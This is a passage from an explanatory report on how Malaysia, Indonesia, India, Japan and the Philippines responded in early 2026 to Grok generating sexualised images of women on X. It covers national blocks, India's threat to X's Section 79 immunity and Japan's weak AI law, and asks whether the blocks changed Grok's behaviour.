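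It is also unclear whether Malaysia's block cut off access to the public Grok account on X, which had caused most of the outcry. Fahmi said the block applied to Grok but not to X, and told Parliament that providers were blocking the app on the web and on phones. But the regulator later referred to lifting a restriction on Grok "on the X platform".

Even a perfect national block would have left women exposed to users in other countries, as Britain's later restriction on the Grok app did. Blocking Grok also left other tools available. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads the Indonesian anti-disinformation group Mafindo, supported the block but told Kompas that the government should extend it to 19 nudification apps identified in University of Florida research.

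### India's threat to X's immunity

India never blocked Grok. Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of parliament, wrote to the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complaining that men were using fake accounts to post women's photographs and then asking Grok to sexualise the images. She called this a breach of the women's privacy and possibly a crime, and demanded safeguards in X's AI tools.

On 2 January the technology ministry sent X's chief compliance officer in India a notice with a 72-hour deadline. The ministry told X to remove unlawful content and to review how Grok handled requests and images, according to The Wire (2026). X also had to report what it had done about offending posts and accounts, how the compliance officer had supervised the work, and how it would report crimes to the authorities. The ministry demanded that Grok produce no nudity or sexually explicit material, whether or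 not it showed a real person. This went further than most Western demands and would have stopped lawful adult content.

The ministry's main threat was to X's immunity under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which protects a service from liability for what other people post only if the service takes the care that the law requires. America's Section 230 has no such general condition. The ministry warned that X could lose its Section 79 protection and face prosecution under laws on obscenity, the indecent representation of women and child sexual abuse.

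If X lost its Section 79 immunity, prosecutors or victims would still have to prove that it had broken some other law. But the loss could affect much more than Grok, since X relies on the same immunity for ordinary posts by millions of Indian users.

The ministry extended the deadline to 7 January, and X sent a long reply. X said it respected Indian law, called India a major market and described its policies on removing nonconsensual sexual images. The ministry asked for more information. Unnamed officials said the reply was not defiant but was inadequate, because X had not explained what content it had removed and when, or how it would prevent a repeat (Upstox's *Govt says X’s reply on obscene AI content is still not enough* (2026)).

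X later admitted its mistake, removed content and suspended accounts, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* (2026). X still had its immunity when that article appeared, which was after Indonesia and Malaysia imposed their blocks.

It is unclear whether Section 79 protects Grok's pictures at all. The section is written for services that don't start a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change what it contains. In earlier cases involving MySpace and the shoe designer Christian Louboutin, the Delhi High Court distinguished passive services from active ones, which can lose their protection. Grok looks active, because its developer controls the model, its training and its filters, and the Grok account posts the result. X can argue that Grok makes no picture until a user asks for one.

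A court in Karnataka has also held that a service can lose its immunity by failing to meet Section 79's conditions. X has appealed. That case concerns the government's power to demand removals, so even a final ruling may not decide who is responsible for a picture made by AI.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, accepts that platforms should do more but argues that the ministry has no power to issue general compliance orders of this kind. It wants a law that requires companies to test their systems against misuse and label AI images, and that lets a regulator order the withdrawal of dangerous models. Passing such a law would take longer than sending a threatening letter, but a court could enforce it and X would know what it had to do.

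India changed its general rules in February 2026. Platforms must now label realistic AI-generated content, and they have three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful material after an official order. The government had proposed the labels in October 2025, so the Grok scandal can't have prompted that proposal. Faster removal also doesn't stop Grok from making the pictures.

### Japan's request

Japan took the mildest approach. On 9 January, its Cabinet Office asked X to improve Grok immediately and report its plans. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said X had not answered and the government would consider "all possible options, including legal measures" (The Star's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). Earlier in January, X's Japanese company had said it would permanently freeze accounts that used Grok to make illegal content, according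 to Tokyo Weekender. This repeated Musk's position that users were to blame.

Japan's next step would have been official guidance under its 2025 AI law, according to Bernama's *Japan calls on X to take measures against AI-generated sexualised images* (2026). Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025) shows that this guidance would have had little force. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, and Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. The law sets no penalty for companies that don't comply. Japan could still have used other laws, such as those protecting people's reputations, but only by bringing a separate case.

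### Did the blocks change Grok?

The blocks were fast. Malaysia imposed its block eight days after its first notice, and had restored access three days before the European Commission opened its case over Grok. But a block only puts pressure on a company and doesn't establish whether it broke the law. None of these three blocks led to a reported fine or compensation for anyone in the pictures.

The order of events makes it hard to credit the blocks with the main changes to Grok. X introduced its paywall on 8 January, and xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it had also begun blocking sexualised deepfakes on the Grok account that day. Indonesia acted two days later. By 14 January X was also facing a British investigation, a new Californian one, French prosecutors and India's threat to its legal immunity. The Philippine block came after X's announcement, so it can't have prompted the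 announcement.

Still, only Indonesia and Malaysia had tried to block Grok by the time X announced its wider ban, within four days of Indonesia's order. X also promised to restrict some pictures only where they were illegal, which suggests that it was considering national laws. The two blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but pressure from Britain and California could have led to much the same announcement without them.

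There is little sign that the blocks made Grok safer in those three countries than elsewhere. The January ban on undressing edits applied worldwide, and the promises that officials described in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur sound much like what X was telling everyone. The possible exception is the broad promise reported in Manila, but officials soon described it more narrowly.

The blocks did lead to direct talks. xAI approached the Philippine government almost immediately, while Japan waited at least a week for a reply. But Malaysia and India had received replies without blocking anything, so the threat of action may have been enough to start a conversation, though not to get a satisfactory answer.

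Religious conservatism does not fully explain the blocks, according to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, because other religious societies facing similar harm did not act as aggressively. According to the same analysis, companies will face a patchwork of national rules if governments act alone. Complying with those rules would be a real cost for a small developer, but X has weaker grounds for complaint because it chose to make some of its own restrictions depend on the user's country.

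The governments gave up much of their leverage when they restored access to Grok without published tests. Officials in any of the three countries could first have run a small test like the one Reuters published in February, both on X and in the app, and restored access only if Grok passed.
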